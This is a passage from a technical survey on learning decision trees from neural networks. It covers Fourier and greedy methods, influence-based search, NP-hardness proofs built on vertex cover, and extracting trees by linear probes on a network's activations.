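The learner predicts an output by taking the sign of the sum of the parities it has kept, each weighted by its coefficient. Wherever the sign is wrong, the sum differs from the true value by at least 1. The average squared difference is at most ε, so the sign is wrong on at most an ε fraction of inputs. Servedio gives the running time, including the estimates, as polynomial in d, s and 1/ε. In 2008 Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and Adam Klivans extended the result to agnostic learning, where the function only roughly matches a tree.

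The result is a list of up to s²/ε parities, or a million when s = 100 and ε = 0.01. A reader cannot follow a path through such a list, because every parity contributes to every prediction. However, a nonzero coefficient proves that every variable in its set is relevant. A variable's influence, the probability that flipping it changes the output, is the sum of the squared coefficients of all sets that contain it.

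The queries can also look very different from real data, because late in the search the two inputs in a pair have independent random values on almost every variable. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2018) cites experiments from 1992 in which the images a query algorithm generated from handwritten characters often looked meaningless to people.

Awasthi and colleagues allow only queries that differ from a random example in O(log d) bits. Their algorithm groups coefficients that share a set of variables and enlarges this set one variable at a time, so estimating a group's sum requires changing only the variables in that set. Because the groups overlap, their number is no longer limited by the squares adding up to 1, but trees have most of their weight on small sets, which limits the overlap. The algorithm learns trees with polynomially many leaves in polynomial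 time if the input bits are independent and none of them is nearly constant, though it still outputs a weighted sum rather than a tree.

### Splitting on the most influential variable

A more direct way to get a tree is to build one from the top. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, analyse this procedure:

1. Start with a single leaf.
2. For each leaf, find the variable with the most influence on the function that remains once the tests on the path to that leaf are fixed. Give the leaf a score equal to this influence times the probability that a random input reaches the leaf.
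3. Replace the leaf that has the highest score with a test of its most influential variable.
4. Label every leaf with its more common output. Stop if the error is at most ε, and otherwise return to step 2.

The learner estimates a variable's influence by taking random inputs, flipping that variable and comparing the outputs. These queries are much closer to random examples than the Fourier method's queries are.

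Widely used programs such as ID3, C4.5 and CART also build trees from the top down, but they work from labelled data and choose the test that makes the labels on its two sides most uniform. If the output is the parity of two variables, no single test makes the labels more uniform, so such a program may build a tree of size on the order of 2^d before it does better than guessing. Splitting on influence gives the correct four-leaf tree immediately, because both variables have influence 1.

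The guarantee depends on a theorem of O'Donnell, Saks, Schramm and Servedio. If a tree with s leaves outputs 1 with probability p, some variable has influence at least 4p(1 − p)/log s. For a tree with 100 leaves that outputs 0 and 1 equally often, this lower bound is 0.15.

To measure progress, the proof assigns a cost to the partly built tree. Each leaf contributes the probability of reaching it times the sum of all the variables' influences on the function there. The cost starts at log s or less and is never below the error, and each split reduces it by exactly the score of the leaf. While the error is above ε, a tree with j leaves must have one with a score of at least ε/(j log s). These guaranteed reductions shrink as the tree grows, so the bound on the number of splits is large. With a sharper analysis of the early splits, Blanc and colleagues show that the finished tree has at most

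s^O(log(s/ε) · log(1/ε))

leaves. For fixed ε this is s^O(log s). It doesn't depend on d, unlike the d^O(log s) bound for the Ehrenfeucht–Haussler algorithm. But it is still far from s, since 100^(log 100) is about 2 × 10^13.

### A function that defeats greedy splitting

The most influential variable can be the wrong one to test first. Blanc and colleagues give an example with h levels, each with two switch bits and a data bit. If either switch at the first level is 1, the output is that level's data bit. Otherwise the same rule applies to the second level, and so on. If every switch is 0, the output is one final bit.

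A good tree reads each level's switches before its data bit, so each level adds four leaves, for a total of 4h + 2. Greedy splitting starts with the first level's data bit because it has influence ¾, while each switch has only ¼. The data bit doesn't show whether the first level decides the output, so both branches still have to test the switches and handle all the remaining levels. The tree roughly doubles in size with each level and has 6 · 2^h − 4 leaves. For h = 20, the good tree has 82 leaves and the greedy tree has 6,291,452.

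This function is not hard for the greedy method if some error is acceptable. Only 1 input in 64 gets past the third level, so the method can stop there with an error below 1%. Replacing each data bit with the parity of k bits makes the problem worse. These bits are all more influential than the switches, so the greedy method reads them all before it tests a switch, and the tree then contains 2^k copies of the next level instead of two.

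Blanc and colleagues also change the switches so that most inputs pass through many levels. For any fixed ε below ½, this gives functions that have s-leaf trees but on which the greedy method needs s^Ω(log s) leaves, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent, so the upper bound cannot be improved much.

Greedy splitting can also do badly on natural classes such as monotone functions. Blanc and colleagues disproved conjectures from two earlier papers that it does well on them. They showed that for some monotone functions with s-leaf trees, the method needs about s^((log s)^¼) leaves, and this lower bound also covers ID3, C4.5 and CART. For monotone functions, a variable's influence equals its correlation with the output, so random examples are enough to run the method.

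### Greedy splitting when the bits are biased

All of these bounds assume that each input bit is 1 with probability ½. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same greedy method for product distributions, in which the bits are independent but each has its own probability of being 1. The paper measures influence by redrawing the bit from its own distribution instead of always flipping it.

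Suppose some tree of depth r computes the function and makes Δ tests on an average input. The greedy tree then has at most

max( (eΔ/(εr))^(Δr), e^(Δr) )

leaves. In a full tree, where every path has length log s, both r and Δ equal log s and the bound becomes s^(log s · log(e/ε)). This is slightly better than the 2019 bound and applies to more distributions.

The new bound can be worse for long, thin trees. The tree that outputs 1 only when s − 1 variables are all 1 has depth s − 1 but makes fewer than two tests on average over uniform inputs. For this tree, the new bound is exponential in s, while the 2019 bound is s^O(log s) for fixed ε.

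Neither bound is much use for trees small enough for a person to read. A greedy tree tests only relevant variables, of which there are at most s − 1, so it has at most 2^(s−1) leaves. With ε = 0.01, the new bound for full trees is smaller than 2^(s−1) only for trees with at least 1,024 leaves.

Moakhar and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require the size or depth of the best tree as input. It estimates scores from samples and accepts any split whose score is at least a quarter of the highest, which multiplies the exponents in the bound by four. Their analysis doesn't cover the pruning that programs such as CART do afterwards, or tests that compare a number with a threshold.

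### Pruning a tree down to its influential variables

In the function with switches, the right variable to test first is influential, but not the most influential. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that, for every small tree, a learner can restrict its search to fairly influential variables and still find an accurate tree with at most s leaves.

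The proof prunes an s-leaf tree that computes the function. It replaces a node with one of its two subtrees if the node's variable has influence below some threshold t on the function at that node. Half of the inputs that reach the node already went to that subtree, so their output stays the same. The other half now get the output they would have had with the variable flipped, which differs for less than a fraction t of them. The replacement therefore changes the output on less than a fraction t/2 of the inputs that reach the node.

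A random input passes through at most log s nodes on average in a tree with s leaves, so pruning the whole tree adds an error of at most (t/2) · log s. Replacing a node with one of its subtrees doubles the number of inputs that reach that subtree, so later pruning inside it affects twice as many inputs. The total error still stays within the bound if we keep whichever subtree gives the smaller final error, because the errors in the other subtree disappear.

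With t = 2ε/log s, the error is at most ε. Every node in the pruned tree tests a variable with influence at least t on the function at that node, and the tree has no more leaves than before. The learner cannot carry out this pruning because it has no access to the original tree, but it only relies on the pruned tree's existence.

Few variables can reach the threshold. When an input reaches a leaf after r tests, flipping any variable outside those r leaves the output unchanged. The influences of all the variables therefore add up to at most the average number of tests, which is at most log s. Dividing by t shows that at most

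(log s)²/(2ε)

variables have influence t or more. For a tree with 2^20 leaves (about a million) and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 candidates for the root, although the tree may test up to a million variables.

### Searching over the influential variables

The algorithm looks for the best tree of this kind. It estimates every variable's influence and tries each variable whose influence is above the threshold as the root, with every way of dividing the s leaves between the two subtrees. For each subtree, it fixes the root variable to the matching value and repeats the process on the function that remains. It stops at depth log(s/ε), where it adds a leaf labeled with the more common output, and it keeps the most accurate tree it has found. Different orders of tests can fix the same variables to the same values, so the algorithm stores each result and reuses it.

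The running time depends mainly on how many partial settings (ways of fixing some of the variables) the search can reach. Each step chooses one of at most (log s)²/(2ε) variables and one of two values, which gives (log s)²/ε options. A path has at most log(s/ε) steps, so the number of partial settings is at most about

((log s)²/ε)^log(s/ε).

If ε is fixed, this is (log s)^O(log s). Since log s = 2^(log log s), it equals

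2^O(log s · log log s) = s^O(log log s).

If every variable were a candidate at every step, the same count would give d^O(log s), which is the running time of Mehta and Raghavan's algorithm from 2002. The pruning result replaces d in that expression with a power of log s. The full bound, which includes the time to estimate the influences, is

d² · (s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε)),

up to factors of log d. Blanc and colleagues call this almost polynomial because log log s grows so slowly. It reaches 5 only when a tree has 2^32 leaves, more than four billion.

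The theorem's guarantee is of little practical use for small trees. With s = 100 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is about 0.003, so low that all 99 variables in the tree might pass it. There are about 5 × 10^19 ways to choose 13 of them and fix their values. The search may reach far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

### Networks that only roughly match a tree

The limit on the number of candidates assumes that the function is a small tree. Suppose a network follows a small tree on 90% of inputs but outputs the parity of all d variables on the rest. Flipping any variable changes the parity, so every variable has an influence of about 0.1 or more, and all of them may pass the threshold.

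Blanc and colleagues solve this by replacing the network's output on x with its average over random variations of x, in which each bit has a small probability η of taking a new random value. This smoothing multiplies the coefficient of a parity of m bits by (1 − η)^m. With η = 0.05, the coefficient of a parity of 100 bits shrinks to 0.6% of its original size, while that of a single variable keeps 95%. Smoothing changes a small tree's output little, because on a typical input that output depends on only a few bits.

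After smoothing, at most on the order of 1/(ηt) variables have influence t or more, whatever the original function was. The search then works as before, although each value of the smoothed function takes many queries to estimate. If the best tree with s leaves disagrees with the network on a fraction opt of inputs, the algorithm finds, within the same time bound, a tree with at most s leaves that disagrees on a fraction of at most opt + ε.

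These are the guarantees of the three methods for uniform inputs and fixed ε:

| Method | Access | Time | Output | If the network only roughly matches a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kushilevitz and Mansour | Queries | Polynomial in d and s | Sign of a weighted sum of parities | Works, in the 2008 extension |
| Greedy splitting, Blanc and colleagues (2019) | Queries that flip one bit of a random input | Polynomial in d, times s^O(log s) | Tree with up to s^O(log s) leaves | No guarantee in the 2019 analysis |
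| Search over influential variables, Blanc and colleagues (2021) | Queries | Polynomial in d, times s^O(log log s) | Tree with at most s leaves | Works |

For monotone functions, the 2021 algorithm needs only random examples, and the number of examples is polynomial in s/ε and log d.

### Is polynomial time possible?

In 2022 Blanc and colleagues posed the open problem of finding a query algorithm that learns trees with s leaves under the uniform distribution, outputs a tree, and runs in time polynomial in d, s and 1/ε. The problem was open even if the output tree could have more than s leaves. The Fourier method already predicts the function in polynomial time, so the difficulty is in producing a tree.

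They suggest two ways to speed up the search. One is to consider many candidates only near the top of the tree. With polylog(s) candidates at each of the first log s/log log s levels and a constant number at each level below, the algorithm would run in polynomial time, but nobody knows whether it would still find an accurate tree. The other is to choose about log log s levels at once. This would also take polynomial time if some test could narrow the choice to polylog(s) arrangements, but influence alone may not be enough to narrow it that far.

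An easier first step would be a polynomial-time algorithm for monotone functions. Another would be to allow more compact outputs that people might still be able to read, such as branching programs, which are like decision trees except that their paths can merge.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, July 2026) relies on the 2021 bound for a new result about learning trees.

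### Checking a tree against real inputs

That new result deals with the assumption that inputs are uniform. All three methods may ignore a branch that few uniformly random inputs reach, even if most real inputs reach it.

Bun and colleagues' algorithm receives samples from the real distribution D and can query the function. It either returns a tree with at most s leaves whose error under D is within ε of the best possible, or rejects D. If D is uniform, it very probably returns a tree.

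The algorithm first runs the 2021 method on uniform inputs. It then tests whether any small tree can distinguish D from the uniform distribution, using queries to separate the inputs with output 0 from those with output 1. If none can, every small tree has nearly the same error under both distributions, so the best tree for uniform inputs is also close to the best for D. This test takes much longer than finding the tree and raises the total time to (d/ε)^O(log(s/ε)).

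Most real data would probably fail the test. If even one input bit is 1 in 60% of cases, a tree with two leaves can distinguish the data from uniform bits. The algorithm may then return nothing, and finding a small tree under arbitrary distributions is NP-hard even with queries.

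## Why finding the smallest tree is hard even with full knowledge of the network

In 2023 Koch and colleagues settled a question open since 1993 by proving that finding the smallest decision tree under an arbitrary distribution is NP-hard for learners with queries. In their theorem, a tree with s internal nodes, or tests, exactly computes a function on d bits, where s is at most proportional to d. The learner can query the function and draw samples from the distribution. There is a constant ε > 0 such that, if a polynomial-time learner could always return a tree with at most s tests and error at most ε, a randomised algorithm could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

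The paper also concludes that the task takes exponential time if satisfiability does. The NP-hardness itself doesn't depend on that stronger assumption.

### Why the older proofs fail with queries

The proof starts from a problem about graphs. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join pairs of them. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. For example, if the edges join vertex 1 to 2 and vertex 2 to 3, vertex 2 alone is a cover. Finding the smallest cover is NP-hard. Finding one within a certain constant factor of the smallest size is also NP-hard, even when every vertex has only a few edges.

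Earlier proofs were about learners that see only random examples. They used set cover, which is more general than vertex cover, but the same idea works for graphs. Each vertex becomes a variable, and each edge becomes an input with 1s at its two ends and label 1. The all-0 input has label 0. For the path, the examples are 110 and 011 with label 1, and 000 with label 0. An "or" of variables fits these examples exactly when those variables form a vertex cover, so a learner that finds the smallest such formula also finds the smallest cover.

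A learner with queries can solve this problem easily. If the target is x2, it queries 100, 010 and 001 and gets 1 only for 010. But someone using the learner to find the smallest cover has to answer those queries, and the answers depend on that cover, which they don't yet know. Random examples avoid this difficulty because their labels are the same for every cover.

### A function that recognises edges

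Koch and colleagues chose a target that outputs 1 when the 1s in the input mark the two ends of an edge and nothing else. For the path, it outputs 1 on 110 and 011 and 0 on the other six inputs. Anyone with a list of the edges can answer every query, but the size of the smallest tree still depends on the smallest cover.

In any tree that computes this function, the path followed by the all-0 input must test at least one end of every edge. If it tested neither end of some edge, the input for that edge would follow the same path and wrongly get output 0. The variables on the path therefore form a cover, so the path has at least c tests, where c is the size of the smallest cover.

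Outside the all-0 path, the tree needs at least one test for each edge. The input for an edge leaves the path at the first of the edge's two ends that the path tests. The tree must then test the other end, because switching it off changes the output from 1 to 0. No two edges can share this test. If their inputs leave the path at different places, they enter different subtrees, and if they leave at the same place, the other ends are different vertices. With m edges, the tree therefore has at least c + m tests.

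For the three-vertex path, this bound is 1 + 2 = 3, and the smallest tree has four tests. It tests x2 first, outputs 0 if x2 is 0, and otherwise uses three tests to check whether exactly one of x1 and x3 is 1. A tree that starts with x1 needs five tests, because both branches still depend on x2 and x3.

A vertex cover of size c gives a tree with at most c + m + mn tests, where n is the number of vertices and m is the number of edges. The tree tests the vertices in the cover until it finds a 1, looks for a second 1 among that vertex's neighbours, and then checks that all the other vertices are 0. These last checks account for the mn term, which is a problem for the proof. In a graph with 1,000 vertices and 1,500 edges, mn is 1.5 million while c is at most 1,000, so these bounds on the tree's size barely constrain c.

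### Amplifying the effect of the cover

To fix this, Koch and colleagues add ℓ copies of every variable. The new function outputs 1 when the original variables mark an edge and all the copies of that edge's two ends are also 1. The copies of other vertices can have any value. A tree must therefore test every copy of an edge's ends, but it only has to check the original variables to confirm that the other vertices are 0. This multiplies c + m by ℓ + 1 and leaves mn unchanged:

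(ℓ + 1)(c + m) ≤ tests in the smallest tree ≤ (ℓ + 1)(c + m) + mn.

When ℓ + 1 is larger than mn, the size of the smallest tree determines c. For the three-vertex path, mn is 6, so ℓ = 6 is large enough. The function then has 21 input variables, and its smallest tree has between 21 and 27 tests. If the two edges shared no vertex, the smallest cover would have two vertices and the tree would need at least 28 tests.

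A fast learner would therefore make it fast to find the size of the smallest cover. One would run the learner on this function, answer its queries from the list of edges, and count the tests in the tree it returned. Even approximating the smallest cover is hard, so ℓ only needs to be proportional to n, and the function has on the order of n² inputs.

### A few inputs that force a large tree

The learner is allowed some error, so the proof must also rule out a much smaller tree that is wrong on a few inputs. The lower bound uses only three kinds of input: the all-0 input, an input for each edge in which every copy of both endpoints is set to 1, and those edge inputs with a single 1 changed to 0. For the path with six copies, these are 31 of about two million inputs. Any tree that is right on these 31 has at least 21 tests, whatever it outputs elsewhere. Koch and colleagues call such a set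 a coreset.

If D picks one of the 31 inputs uniformly, a tree with error below 1/31 must be correct on all of them, so the learner has to return a large tree. Bigger graphs have bigger coresets, so this argument applies only to smaller errors. A tree that always outputs 0 is wrong only on the edge inputs, whose share of the coreset shrinks as the graph grows.

To rule out a constant error, the proof changes D so that the all-0 input has probability 1/2, the edge inputs have a total of 1/4, and the inputs with a 1 switched off have the other 1/4. A tree that always answers 0 then has an error of 1/4. A tree with a small enough error must test a set of vertices that covers nearly all the edges, and adding one end of each remaining edge to this set completes the cover. When every vertex has only a few edges, the smallest cover is large enough that these additions make little difference.

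Previous hardness proofs, even those for random examples, applied only to errors that shrink as the problem grows. The 2023 proof covers a constant error ε, but only below 1/64, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm with an error of 5%.

### Why the weights don't help

The proof works even if the learner receives complete descriptions of D and the function, and even if the function is given as a decision tree. Since the set of all n vertices is always a cover, anyone can use it to write out a correct tree in polynomial time, but finding the smallest equivalent tree is hard. For the path with six copies, the tree built from all the vertices has at most 41 tests, while the smallest has between 21 and 27.

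Hans Zantema and Hans Bodlaender proved in 2000 that minimising a given tree is NP-hard, and Detlef Sieling later proved that even approximating the minimum is hard. Koch and colleagues showed that the problem stays hard when the smaller tree only has to match the original on a small given set of inputs.

The edge function is also easy to write as a neural network, using the ReLU units for "and", "or" and "not" described earlier. The network's weights would reveal the whole graph, but an algorithm that turned them into the smallest tree would still have to solve vertex cover. Boix-Adserà describes the hardness as a limit on algorithms that can only evaluate the network. The stronger version of the theorem shows that without some further assumption about the network, access to the weights isn't enough either.

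*Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) nevertheless uses existing solvers to find the smallest equivalents of small trees. It turns the original tree into a table with one row per leaf and leaves a blank for every variable that the leaf's path doesn't test. A new tree is equivalent if it classifies every row correctly however the blanks are filled in. The table for the four-test tree above has five rows, one of which has 0 for x2, 0 for the output and blanks for all other variables.

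### Networks that are simple only on real inputs

The junta algorithms assume that the network matches a small junta on every input. If the network matches one only on inputs that occur under D, finding the smallest such junta is also NP-hard. Suppose a network outputs "x1 or x2 or x3", and D produces only 000, 110 and 011. On those inputs, the output always equals x2. A query algorithm would correctly report that all three variables are relevant, but x2 alone is enough under D. In examples built the same way from larger graphs, finding the fewest variables that are enough is the vertex cover problem again.

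Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022), in *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*, studied this situation with both the function and D given explicitly. They proved that finding a k-junta with a sufficiently small error under D takes about d^k time, so queries no longer remove the exponent k. They also proved that the problem for trees takes more than polynomial time, even if the output tree can be any size.

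Both proofs assume the randomised exponential-time hypothesis, as does the junta bound that Beretta cites. For juntas, the paper also quotes a set-cover bound based on a weaker assumption, about how hard it is to find k mutually connected vertices in a graph.

### Accepting a tree several times larger

Finding a tree at most twice the minimum size, which might be readable enough, is also NP-hard. *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) proved that for every constant C there is an error ε for which finding a tree with at most C · s leaves is NP-hard, where s is now the number of leaves in a tree that computes the function.

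The proof takes r separate copies of the edge function, each with its own inputs, and uses the parity of their outputs as the target. If the smallest tree for one copy has s leaves, the smallest tree for the parity has exactly s^r. The four-test tree for the path has five leaves, so the parity of two copies needs 25 leaves and the parity of three needs 125. Taking the parity also widens the gap in tree size between graphs with small covers and graphs with large ones. A 1% difference for one copy becomes a factor of about two for 70 copies.

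The proof also has to cover trees that make some errors. Adding a limited number of tests can make such a tree exact, so it can't be much smaller than the smallest exact tree. For the path with six copies of each variable, and a distribution concentrated on the edge inputs and their one-bit changes, a tree with a 5% error needs at least 19 leaves, compared with the lower bound of 21 for an exact tree.

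The proof requires the error ε to be below 2^(−3r), which shrinks quickly as r grows. For 70 copies, this limit is about 10^−63, and the trees have on the order of n^140 leaves. The theorem therefore rules out a general algorithm that works for every ε, but it gives little information about how hard it is to find a tree of twice the minimum size that is right 99% of the time.

A stronger assumption rules out a larger approximation factor. If satisfiability has no randomised algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time (2^((log n)^c) for a constant c), then no quasipolynomial-time learner can guarantee a tree within a factor of 2^((log s)^γ) of the smallest, for any fixed γ below 1. This assumption is still weaker than the randomised exponential-time hypothesis.

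### What stays possible

No known theorem rules out a polynomial-time query algorithm that returns a tree with s² leaves. The best algorithm for arbitrary distributions is still Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's, which runs in d^O(log s) time. Koch and colleagues conjecture that using queries cannot improve that exponent by more than a constant factor, even if the output tree can be any size.

Finding the smallest tree is easier when the target has a shallow one. If the target has a tree with s leaves and depth proportional to log s, dynamic programming finds a tree with at most s leaves in d^O(log s) time, where d is the number of variables. The edge function doesn't have such a tree for large graphs, because the all-0 path has to contain a whole vertex cover. For trees of any depth, the best exact method takes 2^O(d) time, which is practical only for small d.

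Other output formats allow polynomial time under any distribution. Nader Bshouty showed in 1993 that queries are enough to learn a small tree as a logical formula with three layers of "and" and "or". For monotone functions, Valiant's 1984 paper gave an algorithm that returns a list of rules. It starts with an input whose output is 1 and changes its 1s to 0s one at a time, keeping each change that leaves the output at 1. The remaining 1s form a rule, such as "output 1 if x3 and x8 are both 1", and a monotone tree with s leaves needs at most s rules. Such a list may be as easy to read as a tree. The hardness proof doesn't cover monotone functions, since the edge function outputs 1 on 110 but 0 on 111.

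The proof also doesn't apply to uniform inputs, for which the almost polynomial algorithm described earlier returns a tree with at most s leaves. For the path with six copies, the edge function outputs 1 on one in 16,384 uniformly random inputs, so a tree with a single leaf labelled 0 is already accurate. The proof of the 2022 lower bound uses a specially constructed distribution, although Moakhar and colleagues describe the bound as a result for uniform inputs.

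A learner that must check whether its inputs are uniform loses much of this advantage. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) considers agnostic learners that must either return a reliable answer or reject the distribution. If learning sparse parities with noise is hard, such a learner needs about d^k time for any class that contains the parities of k bits, even with queries. Trees with s leaves include the parities of log s bits, so learning them takes at least about d^(log s) time. For a fixed error, the algorithm by Bun and colleagues comes close to this bound.

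*Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems* (2024) and Vardi's 2026 paper also prove lower bounds, but for learning from random examples, so they don't apply to learners with queries. Servedio's November 2025 survey still cites the 2023 theorem as the hardness result for learning trees with queries.

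## Using the network's activations to extract a tree in polynomial time

Access to the weights doesn't make the smallest tree easy to find, so a polynomial-time method has to assume something about what the network has learned. Boix-Adserà assumes that each step of the tree can be recovered from a weighted sum of the network's activations. Under this assumption, his algorithm extracts a small tree in polynomial time on uniform inputs, while the best query-only method for the same task takes s^O(log log s) time.

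### What the activations must encode

On an input x, a network with m internal units computes a list of m activations, written φ(x). A fixed list of weights w reads a function g from the activations if

w · φ(x) = g(x) for every input x,

where w · φ(x) is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The *linear representation property* holds for a collection of functions if, for each of them, there are weights that read it and have norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) at most τ.

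For a decision tree, the collection contains one function per node, which is the AND of the tests on the path from the root to that node. In the earlier example, where the tree outputs x7 if x3 is 1 and x20 if x3 is 0, the functions are "always true", "x3", "not x3", "x3 and x7", "x3 and not x7", "not x3 and x20", and "not x3 and not x20".

A network can compute a tree without having this property. Two ReLU units are enough for the example:

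max(0, x3 + x7 − 1) + max(0, x20 − x3).

The first unit equals "x3 and x7", and the second equals "not x3 and x20". If x7 and x20 are both 0, both units output 0 whatever x3 is, so no weighted sum of their outputs can recover x3. Adding a unit that copies x3 and one that always outputs 1 gives the network the full property. For instance, "x3 and not x7" equals the copy of x3 minus the first unit.

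The bound τ matters because a unit may encode a condition so weakly that reading it takes very large weights. Training can strengthen the encoding. Boix-Adserà cites proofs that reading a junta on k particular variables from an untrained network may take weights of norm d^Ω(k). After gradient-based training on one junta, the norm needed to read any other junta on the same variables depends only on k.

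### Phase one: growing conditions one literal at a time

The algorithm doesn't know the tree, but it can compute the value of any proposed condition directly from the input. It can therefore test whether the activations encode that condition:

1. Start a list with the condition "always true".
2. Test each condition of the current length with a linear probe. The probe draws uniformly random inputs and looks for weights of norm at most τ that predict the condition's value from the activations. Keep the condition if the average squared error is small.
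3. Extend each surviving condition by one literal, in every possible way, and return to step 2. Stop at a chosen depth R.

With 100 inputs, there are 200 one-literal conditions. If ten of them survive, the next round tests at most 1,980 two-literal conditions instead of all 19,800.

The search very probably finds every condition of the tree down to depth R, because each one extends a shorter condition of the same tree and, by assumption, the probe can read both. This phase uses only the network's activations, not its output.

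### Why few conditions survive

The search would be no better than brute force if most conditions passed the probe. Boix-Adserà's main lemma limits the number of conditions with j literals that can pass to

2^(3j+4) · τ² · B²,

where B is an upper bound on the norm of the activations. The number of inputs, d, doesn't appear.

The reason is easiest to see when the probe reads the conditions exactly. As in the Fourier method, a condition that is the AND of j literals is a sum of parities with coefficients ±2^−j, including the parity of all j variables. If a probe with weights of norm at most τ computes the condition, the activations must correlate with that parity. Multiplying the activations by the parity and averaging over all inputs gives a vector of norm at least 2^−j/τ.

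Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of these norms sum to at most B² over all parities, and at most 4^j · τ²B² sets of j variables can have a readable condition. Each set has 2^j conditions, so at most 8^j · τ²B² conditions are readable in total. The lemma's extra factor of 16 allows for small errors in the reading.

If τB is 10, at most about 52 million five-literal conditions can pass. There are 2.4 billion such conditions on 100 inputs and about 2.7 × 10^19 on 10,000 inputs.

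The published lemma allows an average squared error of 2^(−j−2), which is too loose; its proof requires 2^(−2j−4). If a and b are literals, each +1 when true and −1 when false, then ¼(1 + a + b) differs from their AND (1 when both are true, 0 otherwise) by ¼ on every input. Its squared error is therefore 1/16, which the looser tolerance accepts for j = 2. A network that only copied its inputs, with one constant unit, would then pass on every two-literal condition. With 1,000 inputs there are about two million such conditions, but the lemma's formula gives a limit of about 192,000. Using the stricter tolerance in the probe fixes the proof, and the theorem still holds because the extra accuracy multiplies the running time only by a polynomial in 2^j.

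### Phase two: joining the conditions into a tree

The second phase uses the network's outputs. It draws samples from the input distribution D, runs the network on them and estimates a score for each condition S on the list:

v(S) = Pr[S is true and the output is 1] − Pr[S is true and the output is 0].

A leaf at S adds v(S) to the tree's total if its label is 1 and subtracts v(S) if its label is 0. The total is 2p − 1, where p is the share of inputs on which the tree agrees with the network, so the tree with the highest total is the most accurate.

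In the example with uniform inputs, "always true" scores 0, so a tree with a single leaf agrees with the network half the time. The condition "x7" scores ¼ and "not x7" scores −¼. A tree that tests only x7 therefore has a total of ½ and agrees on 75% of inputs. The correct tree's four leaves contribute ¼ each, for a total of 1 and full agreement.

Dynamic programming then finds the best tree, much as it finds the smallest tree for a truth table. For each condition on the list and each size up to s, the algorithm finds the best subtree starting there, using only tests whose two resulting conditions are also on the list. False conditions left over from phase one add to the running time but don't make the result worse, since the algorithm scores every tree by its agreement with the network.

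### Running time for uniform and arbitrary inputs

Theorem 3.6 gives the running time of the whole procedure for a tree with s nodes and depth r, counting each evaluation of the network and its activations as one step. The time is polynomial in d, m, s, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ and B if D is uniform, and in these quantities and 2^r if D is arbitrary. In both cases the output has at most s nodes and depth at most r. For arbitrary D, the number of samples is polynomial in 1/ε, s, log(d/δ) and log(τB).

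The factor 2^r arises because phase one may have to search to depth r. On uniform inputs it can stop at a depth of about log(s/ε), since few inputs reach deeper nodes. Under another distribution, most inputs may reach the deepest leaves, so the search has to cover all r levels. For the 21-leaf tree that checks whether twenty inputs are all 1, r is 20, and 8^20 is about 10^18. Boix-Adserà lists replacing 2^r with a polynomial in r as an open problem.

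Even on uniform inputs, the guarantee is weak for trees small enough to read. At depth log(s/ε), the factor 8^j in the lemma equals (s/ε)³, which is 10^12 for s = 100 and ε = 0.01.

Phase one probes on uniform inputs even when D is not uniform, because the lemma relies on different parities being uncorrelated, which they aren't under most other distributions. The conditions must therefore be readable from the activations on random bit strings as well as on real data.

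### Why NP-hardness still stands

Every decision tree for the edge functions used to prove the NP-hardness theorem is deep, because the all-0 path has to test every vertex in some vertex cover. In a graph with 1,500 edges and at most three edges at each vertex, a cover has at least 500 vertices, so 2^r is at least 2^500. Theorem 3.6 therefore doesn't give a polynomial running time for these functions, whatever the activations encode.

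Even without the factor 2^r, the assumption would still exclude the hard cases. Finding a smallest vertex cover this way would require a network that encodes the paths of a smallest tree. The conditions along that tree's longest path specify which vertices of the cover are 0, so adding units for them requires already knowing the cover. The network could instead encode the paths of a larger tree, such as the one that uses every vertex as the cover, but then the algorithm guarantees only a tree no larger than that one.

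The assumption is most useful for uniform inputs and shallow trees, which the hardness proof doesn't cover.

We can't verify the assumption directly beforehand, because it concerns a tree we don't have yet. The extracted tree is easy to check, though. If it agrees with the network on 461 fresh samples from D, its error is below 1% with 99% confidence. This check doesn't show that the tree is the smallest possible.

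### Tests on random trees

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on random trees of depth 2 to 5 over 100 input bits, five at each depth. For each tree he trained a five-layer residual network (ResNet), in which shortcut connections let signals skip layers. The training set had 100,000 random samples for depths 2 to 4 and 1,000,000 for depth 5.

The implementation replaces the probe's error threshold with a ranking. It trains each probe for 100 steps on 1,000 samples, measures its error on 10,000 others, and keeps a fixed number of the best conditions at each level. These are some of the results, where agreement is the share of inputs on which the extracted tree matches the true one:

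| Depth | Conditions kept per level | Agreement for the five trees | Average number of probes | Share of brute-force probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100% for all | 2,141 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 100% for four, 87% for one | 4,090 | 0.31% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% for all | 18,341 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 10 | 74% to 88% | 6,023 | 0.009% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% for all | 93,519 | 0.15% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% to 81% | 7,930 | 0.0003% |
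| 5 | 200 | 100% for three, 96% and 94% for two | 131,617 | 0.005% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 100% for four, 97% for one | 539,362 | 0.02% |

Brute force would probe every possible condition up to the tree's depth, about 2.5 billion at depth 5. One depth-5 tree has a remaining error of 3%, about what a single wrong leaf out of 32 would cause.

These results are good evidence that the trained networks encode the conditions of their trees more readably than nearly all other conditions. They are weaker evidence for the property itself, because a ranking can succeed even if every probe has a noticeable error, as long as the true conditions have smaller errors than most false ones.

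The experiment also doesn't show that activations are needed for trees of this size, because it doesn't compare against a query-only method. A tree of depth 3 tests at most seven variables. If the network matches the tree exactly, the junta algorithm can recover it with 99% probability using about 1,100 queries, without training any probes. Reading activations should help more with trees that have too many variables for a truth table. Of the trees tested here, only those of depth 5, with up to 31 variables, come close to having that many.

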